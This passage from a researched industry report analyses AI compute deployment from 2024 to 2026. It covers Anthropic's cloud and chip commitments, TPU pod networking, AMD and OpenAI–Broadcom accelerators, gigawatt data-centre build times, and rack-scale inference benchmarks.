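| AMD, July 2026 | Up to 2 GW, starting in the first half of 2027 | MI355X GPUs and the first Helios racks |

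Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how far its contracts are ahead of its hardware. By 30 June 2026, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its computing bill for the quarter ending that day was $5.6 billion, so the leases equal more than 14 years of spending at that rate.

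Anthropic has promised three cloud companies a minimum of about $276 billion. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The contracts are therefore good evidence of demand but little evidence of how soon the chips will arrive. Anthropic also plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's AI chips that it doesn't expect to receive before 2028, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*.

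The best available figure for Anthropic's operating capacity is a rough estimate from 22V Research (2026), which used the company's announced deals to arrive at about 2 GW across all types of chips at the beginning of 2026. 22V Research also reported that Broadcom expected demand from Anthropic to be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028.

Selling TPUs to outsiders removes some of the advantages of an in-house chip. Until 2026 Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and it installed them in buildings it had designed for them. Many of Anthropic's chips will go into other companies' buildings, and lenders have to approve the purchase. In one deal worth $63 billion, banks and investors are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom had to guarantee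 up to about $43 billion of the value. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA explained that TPUs are harder than Nvidia GPUs to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

### How a TPU pod links thousands of chips

Google calls its scale-up systems pods, and they can hold more than a hundred times as many chips as an NVL72 rack. Each Ironwood chip has direct links to six neighbours, two in each of three dimensions. The links wrap around at the edges so every row of chips forms a ring, an arrangement called a torus. Each rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each edge. Optical fibres run from the faces of the cube to switches that use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Google can turn the mirrors to join 144 cubes into a pod of 9,216 chips, divide the pod into smaller slices, or route around a faulty cube.

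| Scale-up system | Launch | Accelerators | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 server | November 2023 | 8 | 1.1 TB |
| Google TPU v5p pod | December 2023 | 8,960 | 850 TB |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | 72 | 13.4 TB |
| Google Trillium pod | May 2024 | 256 | 8.2 TB |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | December 2024 | 64 | 6.1 TB |
| Google Ironwood pod | April 2025 | 9,216 | 1,770 TB |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | December 2025 | 144 | 20.7 TB |
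| AMD Helios | July 2026 | 72 | 31 TB |

The pod serves a single model less well than its size suggests. The switches in an Nvidia rack connect all the GPUs at full speed, but in a torus, data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between and uses some of their bandwidth. This slows mixture-of-experts models in particular.

An Ironwood chip can send about 600 gigabytes a second, or 200 in each dimension. If all chips send equally to all others, data travels over an average of *k*/4 links in a ring of *k* chips. Each chip can then send at most 200 ÷ (*k*/4) = 800/*k* gigabytes a second, where *k* is the number of chips along the slice's longest side.

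| Ironwood slice | Chips | HBM | Most each chip can send to all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 12 TB | 200 GB/s |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 98 TB | 100 GB/s |
| 16 × 24 × 24 (full pod) | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 33 GB/s |

A mixture-of-experts model spread over a full pod would have less bandwidth per chip than the 50 gigabytes a second of an ordinary network card in a Hopper server, so a slice of a few dozen to a few hundred chips is more likely to be useful for serving. Google appears to have designed the TPU 8i to address this problem. The chip is meant mainly for serving, comes in pods of 1,152, and replaces the torus with a layout in which data passes through fewer chips.

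### Could Google's partners serve very large models first?

The hardware argument for Google is strong. A slice of 512 Ironwood chips has seven times the memory of an NVL72 rack. Each chip can read all of its HBM in about 26 milliseconds, within the limit of 37.5 milliseconds per pass used for Hopper.

In theory, the network is also fast enough. The ideal model for the training budgets of 2024, with its experts spread over the 512-chip slice, would need 28 milliseconds of network time per pass, half as much as on Hopper servers. At 8 bits per weight, the model's 4.2 trillion total parameters would also fit into a single cube of 64 chips, which would cut the network time to 14 milliseconds.

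Google also had large pods years before Nvidia had rack-scale systems. In 2021 it announced the TPU v4, with pods of 4,096 chips and 131 terabytes of HBM. The size of its scale-up systems would not have stopped Google from serving a model of several trillion parameters in 2023 or 2024.

The timing is less favourable for Google's partners. Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs was due in 2026, but Nvidia's customers had been receiving NVL72 racks in volume since early 2025. Anthropic used TPUs before the October 2025 agreement, but it has not said how many or for which models. Trainium2, its other main chip, offered a smaller gain. The pipeline calculation used for Hopper gives one Trainium2 UltraServer a limit of 6 trillion parameters at 4 bits or 3 trillion at 8 bits. That is more than five times the limit for an H200 server, but well below what an NVL72 rack can hold.

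Anthropic's mix of hardware could also limit the size of its models. The company has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, based on which chips suit the task and are available. A model that needs a large TPU slice could not move freely to the other hardware, so Anthropic would lose some of that flexibility.

The calculations for TPUs are also best cases. They assume that passing data through other chips causes no delay and that traffic is spread evenly, which it wouldn't be if some experts were used more than others. Even on a large pod, a model with hundreds of billions of active parameters isn't cheap to run, because of the arithmetic it requires.

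Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their Gemini and Claude models, or how many chips serve one copy of a model. Google could probably serve very large models before Nvidia's customers could, but without these figures it is unknown whether it did. The evidence that Anthropic had a head start is much weaker.

### AMD's eight-GPU generations

AMD launched its first successful AI accelerator, the MI300X, in December 2023. Each GPU had 192 GB of HBM, so a server of eight had 1.5 TB, compared with 640 GB for an H100 server. The extra memory made the MI300X attractive for large models. By October 2024, within ten months of launch, Meta was serving all live traffic for its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on MI300X GPUs.

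AMD's MI300 generation reached a gigawatt 18 months after launch at the earliest, and possibly never did. AMD's revenue from its Instinct GPUs passed $5 billion in 2024. At the $10,000 to $15,000 that You et al. assume for an MI300X, that would buy at most 330,000 to 500,000 GPUs. With a rated power of 750 watts each and the usual multiplier, they would draw 0.4 to 0.65 GW. You et al. estimate another $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion of Instinct revenue in the first half of 2025, which would bring the total to between 0.6 and 1.0 GW.

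AMD's accelerator sales were weak in early 2025 for two reasons. The United States blocked exports of the MI308, the accelerator AMD made for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge as a result. The MI325X, an MI300X with more memory, reached customers at about the same time as Nvidia's B200, and demand for it was lower than AMD had expected.

The next generation, the MI350 series, moved much faster. AMD launched it in June 2025, ahead of schedule, and You and colleagues estimate that it made up most of Instinct revenue in the following quarter. But based on their prices, AMD sold at most about 110,000 of these GPUs that quarter, a small addition to the world's computing capacity compared with the around one million Blackwells Nvidia shipped in the three months to October.

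### Helios and OpenAI's first gigawatt

Helios, AMD's competitor to the NVL72, has 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 CPUs. The MI455X is the version of the MI450 series for AI work. AMD showed the design for Helios in June 2025. In October it announced an agreement to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of GPUs over several years, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026.

AMD paid for the commitment partly with its own stock. OpenAI and Meta, which has a similar deal for up to 6 GW, each received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares if they bought enough GPUs and met other conditions. A company that makes chips for its own data centres does not need such incentives.

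In November 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company would "start deploying" OpenAI's first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. This did not commit AMD to having the full gigawatt in operation by December. At the launch in July 2026, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) said OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter, with deployments accelerating throughout 2027. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported then that the first shipments were still to come.

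AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter, according to Sina's report on AMD's November earnings call, *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026). By then the first Helios racks were running models and other workloads at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These may have been small trials. Meta was testing and validating Helios in July, according to IT-Online's *AMD launches full-stack compute for agentic AI* (2026), and was still testing early systems in November, according to Reuters. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD's Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) also reported that the customers' full buildouts were not complete.

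AMD's revenue forecast suggests that it was not yet close to deploying a gigawatt. The company expected total revenue of about $17.0 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. Its data-centre business, which includes CPUs, brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. If all the growth came from that business, it would bring in about $12 billion in the fourth. A gigawatt of GB200 GPUs costs $16 billion to $20 billion at Epoch AI's prices. AMD's GPUs may be cheaper, but the company also had to divide the early racks among five large customers and keep selling CPUs and older GPUs.

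AMD therefore met its date for starting the deployment, but there is no evidence that OpenAI had a gigawatt running by November. TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD hardware, will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of MI455X capacity under the AMD partnership, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). The first of that capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. OpenAI's first full gigawatt of Helios seems most likely to arrive during 2027, 6 to 17 months after launch.

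Anthropic's first gigawatt of Helios will start at about the same time as TensorWave's. According to SVDaily's *Anthropic to Deploy 2 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026), the deployment begins in the first half of 2027, and the companies gave no completion date.

### OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

OpenAI is also developing its own accelerator. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 GW of custom chips and networking, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029, according to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*. On 24 June 2026 the companies presented the first chip, Jalapeño, which is designed to serve language models, not train them.

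OpenAI said Jalapeño had gone from design to production in nine months. Broadcom specified in its release that the nine months ended at tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry. The foundry then needs several months to make the first chips, so design work must have begun before the October 2025 announcement.

In June, samples were running in the lab at their intended speed and power, and the test workloads included a version of OpenAI's coding model. The Tribune's *OpenAI, Broadcom roll out Jalapeno AI chip for LLM inference* gives the end of 2026 as the target for initial deployment. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said early samples cut serving costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU, but HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* notes that all performance figures came from the companies.

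The schedule is plausible for a first delivery. Blackwell took five to seven months to go from customer samples to production shipments, and the same interval would put Jalapeño's first deployment between late November 2026 and late January 2027. When OpenAI presented the design, it had not announced any Jalapeño chips in service, so the project's 10 GW was still only planned.

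## From delivered chips to gigawatt sites, 2024 to 2026

Nvidia had probably delivered enough Blackwell GPUs to use a gigawatt by March 2025, but no single site had a gigawatt of power for them until June 2026. In between, the GPUs went to many smaller sites while crews worked on the large ones.

### What happens before and after the chips arrive

A developer first needs land, a source of power, and permits for the buildings and any generators. Crews then clear the ground, put up the buildings and install transformers, pumps and cooling equipment. All of this can happen while the foundry is still making the chips, and at a large site it usually has to. In Abilene, Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe is building the first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. Crews began clearing land there at the end of May 2024, about six months before Nvidia sold its first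 Blackwells. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

The remaining steps can't start until the racks are delivered. Technicians move each rack into place, connect it to power, coolant and the network, and test it under load, first alone and then together with other racks. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building took about three months from the first racks to full operation with 50,000 GPUs. Without better evidence, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to operation, which covers interior work, rack installation and networking.

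Delays are expensive because the chips cost more than the rest of the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. If that hardware stays useful for five years, each month it sits idle wastes about $500 million. This helps explain why companies have put servers in tents and paid for their own power plants to open sites a few months sooner.

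### Getting the power

Few local grids can quickly supply an extra gigawatt, so many developers start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later, or use both. Gas plants are fairly quick to build and can run all day. Diesel generators are mostly limited to backup. American sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within hours.

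Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, enough for its first two buildings. For the other six, the developers added a gas plant and a 1 GW substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026. For Colossus 2, its second large site in Memphis, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developers of the Stargate sites are building 6.8 GW of their own generating capacity.

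Grid connections also come with conditions. In central Ohio, a tariff requires Meta and Google to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. This makes it expensive to reserve power for a building that may open late. A developer can sometimes get power it would otherwise be refused by agreeing to cut its use during peak demand, about 1% to 5% of the time.

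Local politics can stop a project altogether. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### How long a gigawatt takes to build

In November 2025, Epoch AI published a study of how long large American sites take to reach 1 GW of facility power. It collected three dates for each site:

- **Start of construction.** The first land clearing or building work visible in satellite images or recorded in permits.
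- **First operation.** The first sign of a live electrical load, from official documents or from images of a finished building with its power and cooling equipment in place.
- **One gigawatt.** The earliest date on which permits, company statements or the estimated cooling capacity put the whole campus at 1 GW or more.

The time from the start of construction to reaching a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. In its newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) said this showed that build times "can be 2 years or less".

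The dates are approximate because sharp satellite images are sporadic and a site's actual cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on fan speed. Companies also measure construction time from different starting points. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at Amazon's New Carlisle campus began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI found land clearing there in February 2024 and estimates that the seven buildings were operational in June 2025, 16 months later.

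A more serious limitation is that no site had reached 1 GW when the study came out, so the end dates were forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. By Epoch AI's later estimates, Colossus 2 took 15 months, New Carlisle 25 and Abilene 29. Only Colossus 2 took less than two years, and xAI had bought an existing warehouse for it.

### Five forecasts for 2026

Epoch AI predicted in November 2025 that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Its current estimates, from its overview of its data at the end of November 2026, are in IT power. The table shows them as facility power, calculated by multiplying IT power by 1.2 to 1.4, the range of Epoch AI's default factors.

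| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | IT power, November 2026 | Equivalent facility power | When it passed 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24–1.45 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.50–1.74 GW | By mid-June 2026 |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | 0.76–0.89 GW | Not yet |
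| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81–0.95 GW | Not yet, probably in 2027 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 0.99–1.15 GW | Probably November 2026 |

Three of the five sites have probably reached a gigawatt, two to four months late. The evidence is best for Colossus 2, because its owner's stock-market filing gives chip counts. The site opened in October 2025 with about 110,000 GB200s. It added another 110,000 GB300s by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more GPUs by mid-June, which brought IT power to an estimated 946 MW. SemiAnalysis had been more optimistic than Epoch AI. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported in 2025, when the site had 200 MW, that SemiAnalysis thought a gigawatt was possible within three months, but it took about nine months.

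The March date for New Carlisle is less certain. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus had 910 MW of IT power from that month, based on how long earlier buildings took to open. At that size it would have held about a million Trainium2 chips, nearly three quarters of the 1.4 million that Amazon said had "landed" by February. That is a very high share for one campus, so some of the buildings may have opened later.

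Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch AI assumes the last two opened at the start of November, based on an earlier building that took seven months to open from a similar stage.

The Fayetteville site near Atlanta, which Microsoft calls Fairwater, began operations in October 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Epoch AI had doubted from the start that the site would quite reach 1 GW, so the shortfall may have more to do with its size than with a delay.

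Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the clearest example of a missed target. Meta is combining ordinary data centres, rented buildings and weatherproof tents there, and the tents were ready before their power plants. On 31 August 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat from the vents of four tents in a group of six. The other two were cold. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the plant beside them was running. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but had no power plant in operation. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* expected six of them to get power by the end of November, but the other six may have to wait until mid-2028 for a third plant. On its schedule, the site should pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027, depending on the conversion factor.

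A gigawatt of IT power is harder to reach. New Carlisle exceeded it in October 2026, but by only 37 MW on a rough estimate. Colossus 2 exceeded it by a wider margin in November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated its IT power at 946 MW early that month and 1,246 MW by the end.

After launch, a chip takes much longer to reach a gigawatt at one site than to reach a gigawatt of total deliveries. Blackwell took 11 to 12 months to reach a gigawatt of deliveries, about 27 months to reach a gigawatt of facility power at one site, and up to 32 months to reach a gigawatt of IT power there. Trainium2 took about 28 months to reach a gigawatt of facility power at New Carlisle and 35 months to reach a gigawatt of IT power.

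### The record for one site

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The trend is based on only ten data points. When Epoch AI simulated errors in its estimates, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

In the June analysis, Prometheus set a record in late May with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. By October, Epoch AI had cut its estimate for that time to 419,000, so New Carlisle would have kept the record until Colossus 2 overtook it. The record still doubled about every seven months, rising from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the first Colossus in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026.

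The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which accounts for the difference.

Epoch AI expects the record for the largest site to stall. It knows of no site that will be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It expects two very large projects, one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the record back to the trend around the end of that year.

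### The sceptics' case

In a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron, a writer who considers the AI boom a bubble, argued that companies had opened far less capacity than they claimed. He wrote that nobody had yet built a 1 GW data centre. He reported that nearly two years after work began at Abilene, only two buildings of about 103 MW each were running, and a third was complete but had "barely any gear inside it".

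Epoch AI's evidence supports his account of Abilene at the time. Oracle had said in late April that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI did not count the third and fourth buildings until 23 May. But by September, Oracle had delivered three times as much capacity as in April.

Zitron was also right that no site had a gigawatt of IT power in May, although New Carlisle had probably passed a gigawatt of facility power in March. He had a good point about how companies describe such sites. Amazon called Project Rainier "fully operational" in October 2025, when only seven of New Carlisle's 30 planned buildings were running.

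Zitron doubted Microsoft most of all. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that the company added about a gigawatt in each of two consecutive quarters. Zitron could find at most 342 MW at Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, with 117 MW in Wisconsin and 225 MW near Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives estimates about three times as high, with 369 MW in Wisconsin and 636 MW near Atlanta.

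Zitron got his figure for Atlanta by adding up the backup generators in the permits for three buildings. That figure is too low if Microsoft does not have backup power for every GPU, which is possible because an operator can choose to let training jobs stop during a power cut. His figure for Wisconsin comes from a permit application dated August 2023, before Microsoft could have planned for Blackwell racks. But he also cites a local report that Microsoft did not yet consider the Wisconsin site online that spring, when Epoch AI already counted it as operational.

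Even Epoch AI's higher estimates don't confirm Nadella's claim. The two sites have about a gigawatt of IT power between them, and they opened over most of a year. The rest of the claimed capacity could be in ordinary cloud data centres or in buildings that Microsoft rents. Zitron allows for rented capacity but could not find enough of it. He also miscalculates how many H100s could run on the 4 GW that Microsoft says it added in two years. His figure of about 284,600 is roughly the number of eight-GPU servers, so the correct number is about 2.3 million GPUs. That is far more than the 450,000 H100s that he says Microsoft bought in 2024. If Microsoft did add 4 GW, much of it must have been for other hardware.

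He dismisses Epoch AI's estimates in general, citing a figure of 425 MW for the first Colossus, which he puts at about 300 MW. The 425 MW was probably facility power, since it is 1.25 times the 340 MW of IT power given in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The overestimate at Prometheus is stronger evidence for his view, because it shows that a site without power can look finished in satellite images.

### Chips waiting for buildings

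Nadella said in a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025 that a shortage of buildings with power was slowing Microsoft's deployment. He said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in, and that chip supply was no longer its problem.

Epoch AI's data can't directly confirm this because satellite images can't show chips in a warehouse, but the timing fits. Nvidia had been shipping GB200 racks in volume since early 2025. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI lists the Atlanta site at about 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and twice that eight months later, while the Wisconsin site added another 450,000. Microsoft may have filled the new buildings with chips it already had or with later deliveries.

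Other companies had different bottlenecks, and these changed over time.

| Company and period | What arrived last | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most buyers, 2023 | Chips | Waits of 8–11 months for an H100 |
| Oracle and OpenAI, 2025 | The building, by a few months at most | First racks reached Abilene in June, while work on the first building continued |
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Powered buildings | Nadella's statement |
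| Amazon, 2025–2026 | Probably buildings | Generators at New Carlisle still unfinished months after the roofs |
| xAI, 2025–2026 | Power and cooling | Each expansion of Colossus 2 followed new turbines and cooling units |
| Oracle and OpenAI, spring 2026 | Racks or power, unclear which | Zitron's report of a finished but nearly empty building |
| Meta, 2026 | Power plants | Finished tents without power at Prometheus |

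Chips were the main constraint in 2023, but by late 2025 the large buyers were mostly waiting for power and for buildings that could use it. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* also describes power infrastructure as lagging behind computing at xAI. The evidence is strongest for Meta and Microsoft. It is only indirect for Amazon, because unfinished generators do not show whether the chips for the same buildings had arrived.

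Developers can also move a project when one site takes too long or no longer suits them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity elsewhere, while Microsoft took over a 900 MW project next door. Total capacity under construction can therefore keep growing even when a well-known site falls behind.

### Why training needs one site more than serving does

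In a large training run, the GPUs repeatedly have to combine their results before they can continue. A slow connection or a fault can hold up all of them. Spreading the work over several sites adds long-distance links that can fail, so developers have usually trained their largest models at a single site.

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected this to remain normal for two years. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate, the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, and Epoch AI projected that Microsoft's Wisconsin site would have twice that many by September 2027. It has since pushed back its projected completion date for the site to the second quarter of 2028. Colossus 2 should reach only about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, so a developer that wants to sustain that growth may have to connect several sites or train for longer.

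Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated network so that it can train models across both, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described training across several campuses as uncommon and said that developers had shown it to work only at smaller scales than those of the largest training runs.

Scattered sites can serve a model because its copies work independently, so twenty 50 MW sites can serve as many users as one gigawatt site. Distance also adds little delay. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and 50 to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

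For the same reason, an operator can start serving users as soon as the first part of a large site is ready. Abilene's first building had about 700 racks running in September 2025, more than a year before the campus reached its full size. Those racks were enough to run hundreds of copies of a model that fits in one rack.

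## Serving the largest models on rack-scale systems, 2025 to 2026

By June 2025, Microsoft and xAI each had enough Blackwell GPUs to serve a model many times larger than Hopper servers could run at a useful speed. The models that outsiders believe to be that large reached the public about a year later, though their makers have never published their sizes. Larger models probably became widely available after the racks arrived, but the delay suggests that a lack of racks was not the only constraint.

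### How much one rack can serve

The pipeline formula used for Hopper servers also works for racks under the same assumptions, including 4-bit weights and a target of 80 tokens per second for each user.

A GB200 GPU takes 24 ms to read its full memory. The formula gives 75/24 − 1 = 2.1, so the pipeline can be two racks long. Two racks with 13.4 TB each can serve a model of about 27 trillion parameters. A GB300 takes 36 ms, which gives 75/36 − 1 = 1.1. Only one rack fits within the time limit, and its 20 TB of memory can hold a model of about 20 trillion parameters.

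The GB300 rack allows less than the GB200 rack because its memory is larger but no faster. Each HBM stack in a GB300 has twelve layers of memory chips, compared with eight in a GB200. The connection between the stack and the GPU is the same, so both GPUs read 8 terabytes a second, and the GB300 takes 50% longer to read all of its memory.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 racks | Parameters at 4 / 8 bits | GB300 racks | Parameters at 4 / 8 bits |
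|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 147 / 74 trillion | 7 | 140 / 70 trillion |
| 40 | 5 | 67 / 34 trillion | 3 | 60 / 30 trillion |
| 60 | 3 | 40 / 20 trillion | 1 | 20 / 10 trillion |
| 80 | 2 | 27 / 13 trillion | 1 | 20 / 10 trillion |
| 120 | 1 | 13 / 7 trillion | None | – |

As with the H200, the lower bound comes from rounding and from the even split between weights and caches. In practice, the GB300 is at least as good as the GB200, because an operator who leaves a third of its memory empty gets the GB200's speed and capacity. Filling three quarters of a single GB300 rack's memory with weights lets an operator serve a model with 30 trillion parameters at the same speed.

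Either figure is far above the Hopper bound of 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters, and more than developers could have used. The commentator behind the formula assumes that models released in 2026 were trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly what 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips can do in three months. At a sparsity of 8, the best size for that budget is 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB and fit in one GB200 rack.

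The same model would run poorly on eight-GPU Blackwell servers, needing a pipeline of seven B200 servers to give each user about 31 tokens a second. If the model had as many layers as DeepSeek-V3, spreading each layer's experts across servers, as DeepSeek did, would take about 88 ms of network time per pass, compared with about 5 ms inside a rack.

### What the racks gained in tests

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how many tokens each GPU processes per second at a given speed per user. Larger batches raise this throughput but make each user wait longer. In one configuration in *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

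SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the rack with B200 servers on DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. The model ran at 4 bits with multi-token prediction, and prompts and answers were each 1,024 tokens long. The throughput figures include both prompt and answer tokens.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 NVL72, tokens/s per GPU | B200, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio |
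|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The rack's advantage is largest at 125 tokens a second, where a token costs about a quarter as much as on the B200 servers. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the links that carry each token's data to its experts and back in about 120 transfers. Within the rack, the GPUs can keep computing during these transfers, so an operator can spread the experts over 32 GPUs, compared with at most eight in the B200 configurations.

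The gain shrinks to 15 to 20% below 60 tokens a second, probably because the batches are large enough to keep the B200s busy as well. At 250 tokens a second and above, the B200 servers are slightly ahead. Batches are then so small that the best GB200 configurations also spread the experts over only eight GPUs and make little use of the rest of the rack's links.

The peak ratio is uncertain because the GB200 figure at 125 tokens a second is interpolated between SemiAnalysis measurements at 91 and 164. Popular services may also run at speeds where the rack helps less. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives an output speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and at that speed the gain on DeepSeek-R1 was under 20%.

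On Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, the rack's peak throughput was 3.1 times that of B200 servers, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*. Some of that gain came from software, because the rack processed prompts and generated answers on separate GPUs, while the B200 setup did not. In Koparkar's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, Nvidia claims ten times the performance of the H200 for several models, but that comparison also includes the benefit of a newer chip.

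The GB300's extra memory helped over a narrower range of speeds. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The tests ran the model at 4 bits without multi-token prediction. At 27 tokens a second per user, a GB300 processed 6,182 tokens a second, about 2.8 times the GB200's 2,189. The ratio was 1.5 at 36 tokens a second per user and about 1.2 at 16 to 18, where the GB300's higher price cancelled out its gain.

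Each prompt in this test had 8,192 tokens and each answer had 1,024, so prompts made up almost nine tenths of the tokens counted. On the GB200, the model's weights left little memory for processing many prompts together. The GB300 had enough memory for larger batches, which kept the GPUs that generated the answers better supplied with processed prompts.

Later tests did not show a consistent GB300 advantage. SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions on an August 2026 version of the model and found that the two racks performed almost equally per GPU at both 111 and 227 tokens a second. At 169 tokens a second, the GB200 was 46% ahead. The GB200 handled about 43 requests at once in that configuration and the GB300 only about 7, so the difference probably reflects how well engineers had tuned the software for each rack.

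The rack's links do not always help when serving a single user. SemiAnalysis reported that an eight-GPU B200 server produced 340 tokens a second on a 744-billion-parameter model using TileRT, software that serves one request at a time. The fastest GB300 rack with conventional software reached 181 tokens a second.

None of these tests included a model that needs a rack. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take only about 800 GB, roughly half the memory of a B200 server. The rack should help far more with a model of 10 trillion parameters, according to the pipeline formula, but nobody has published a test of a model that size.

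### The largest models of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first of the new models. Fortune (2026) revealed it in March after a data leak. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic described the model in the leaked draft as "very expensive for us to serve".

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cybersecurity specialists and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was skilled at finding security flaws. The company priced it at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in February.

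| Model | Released | Who could use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
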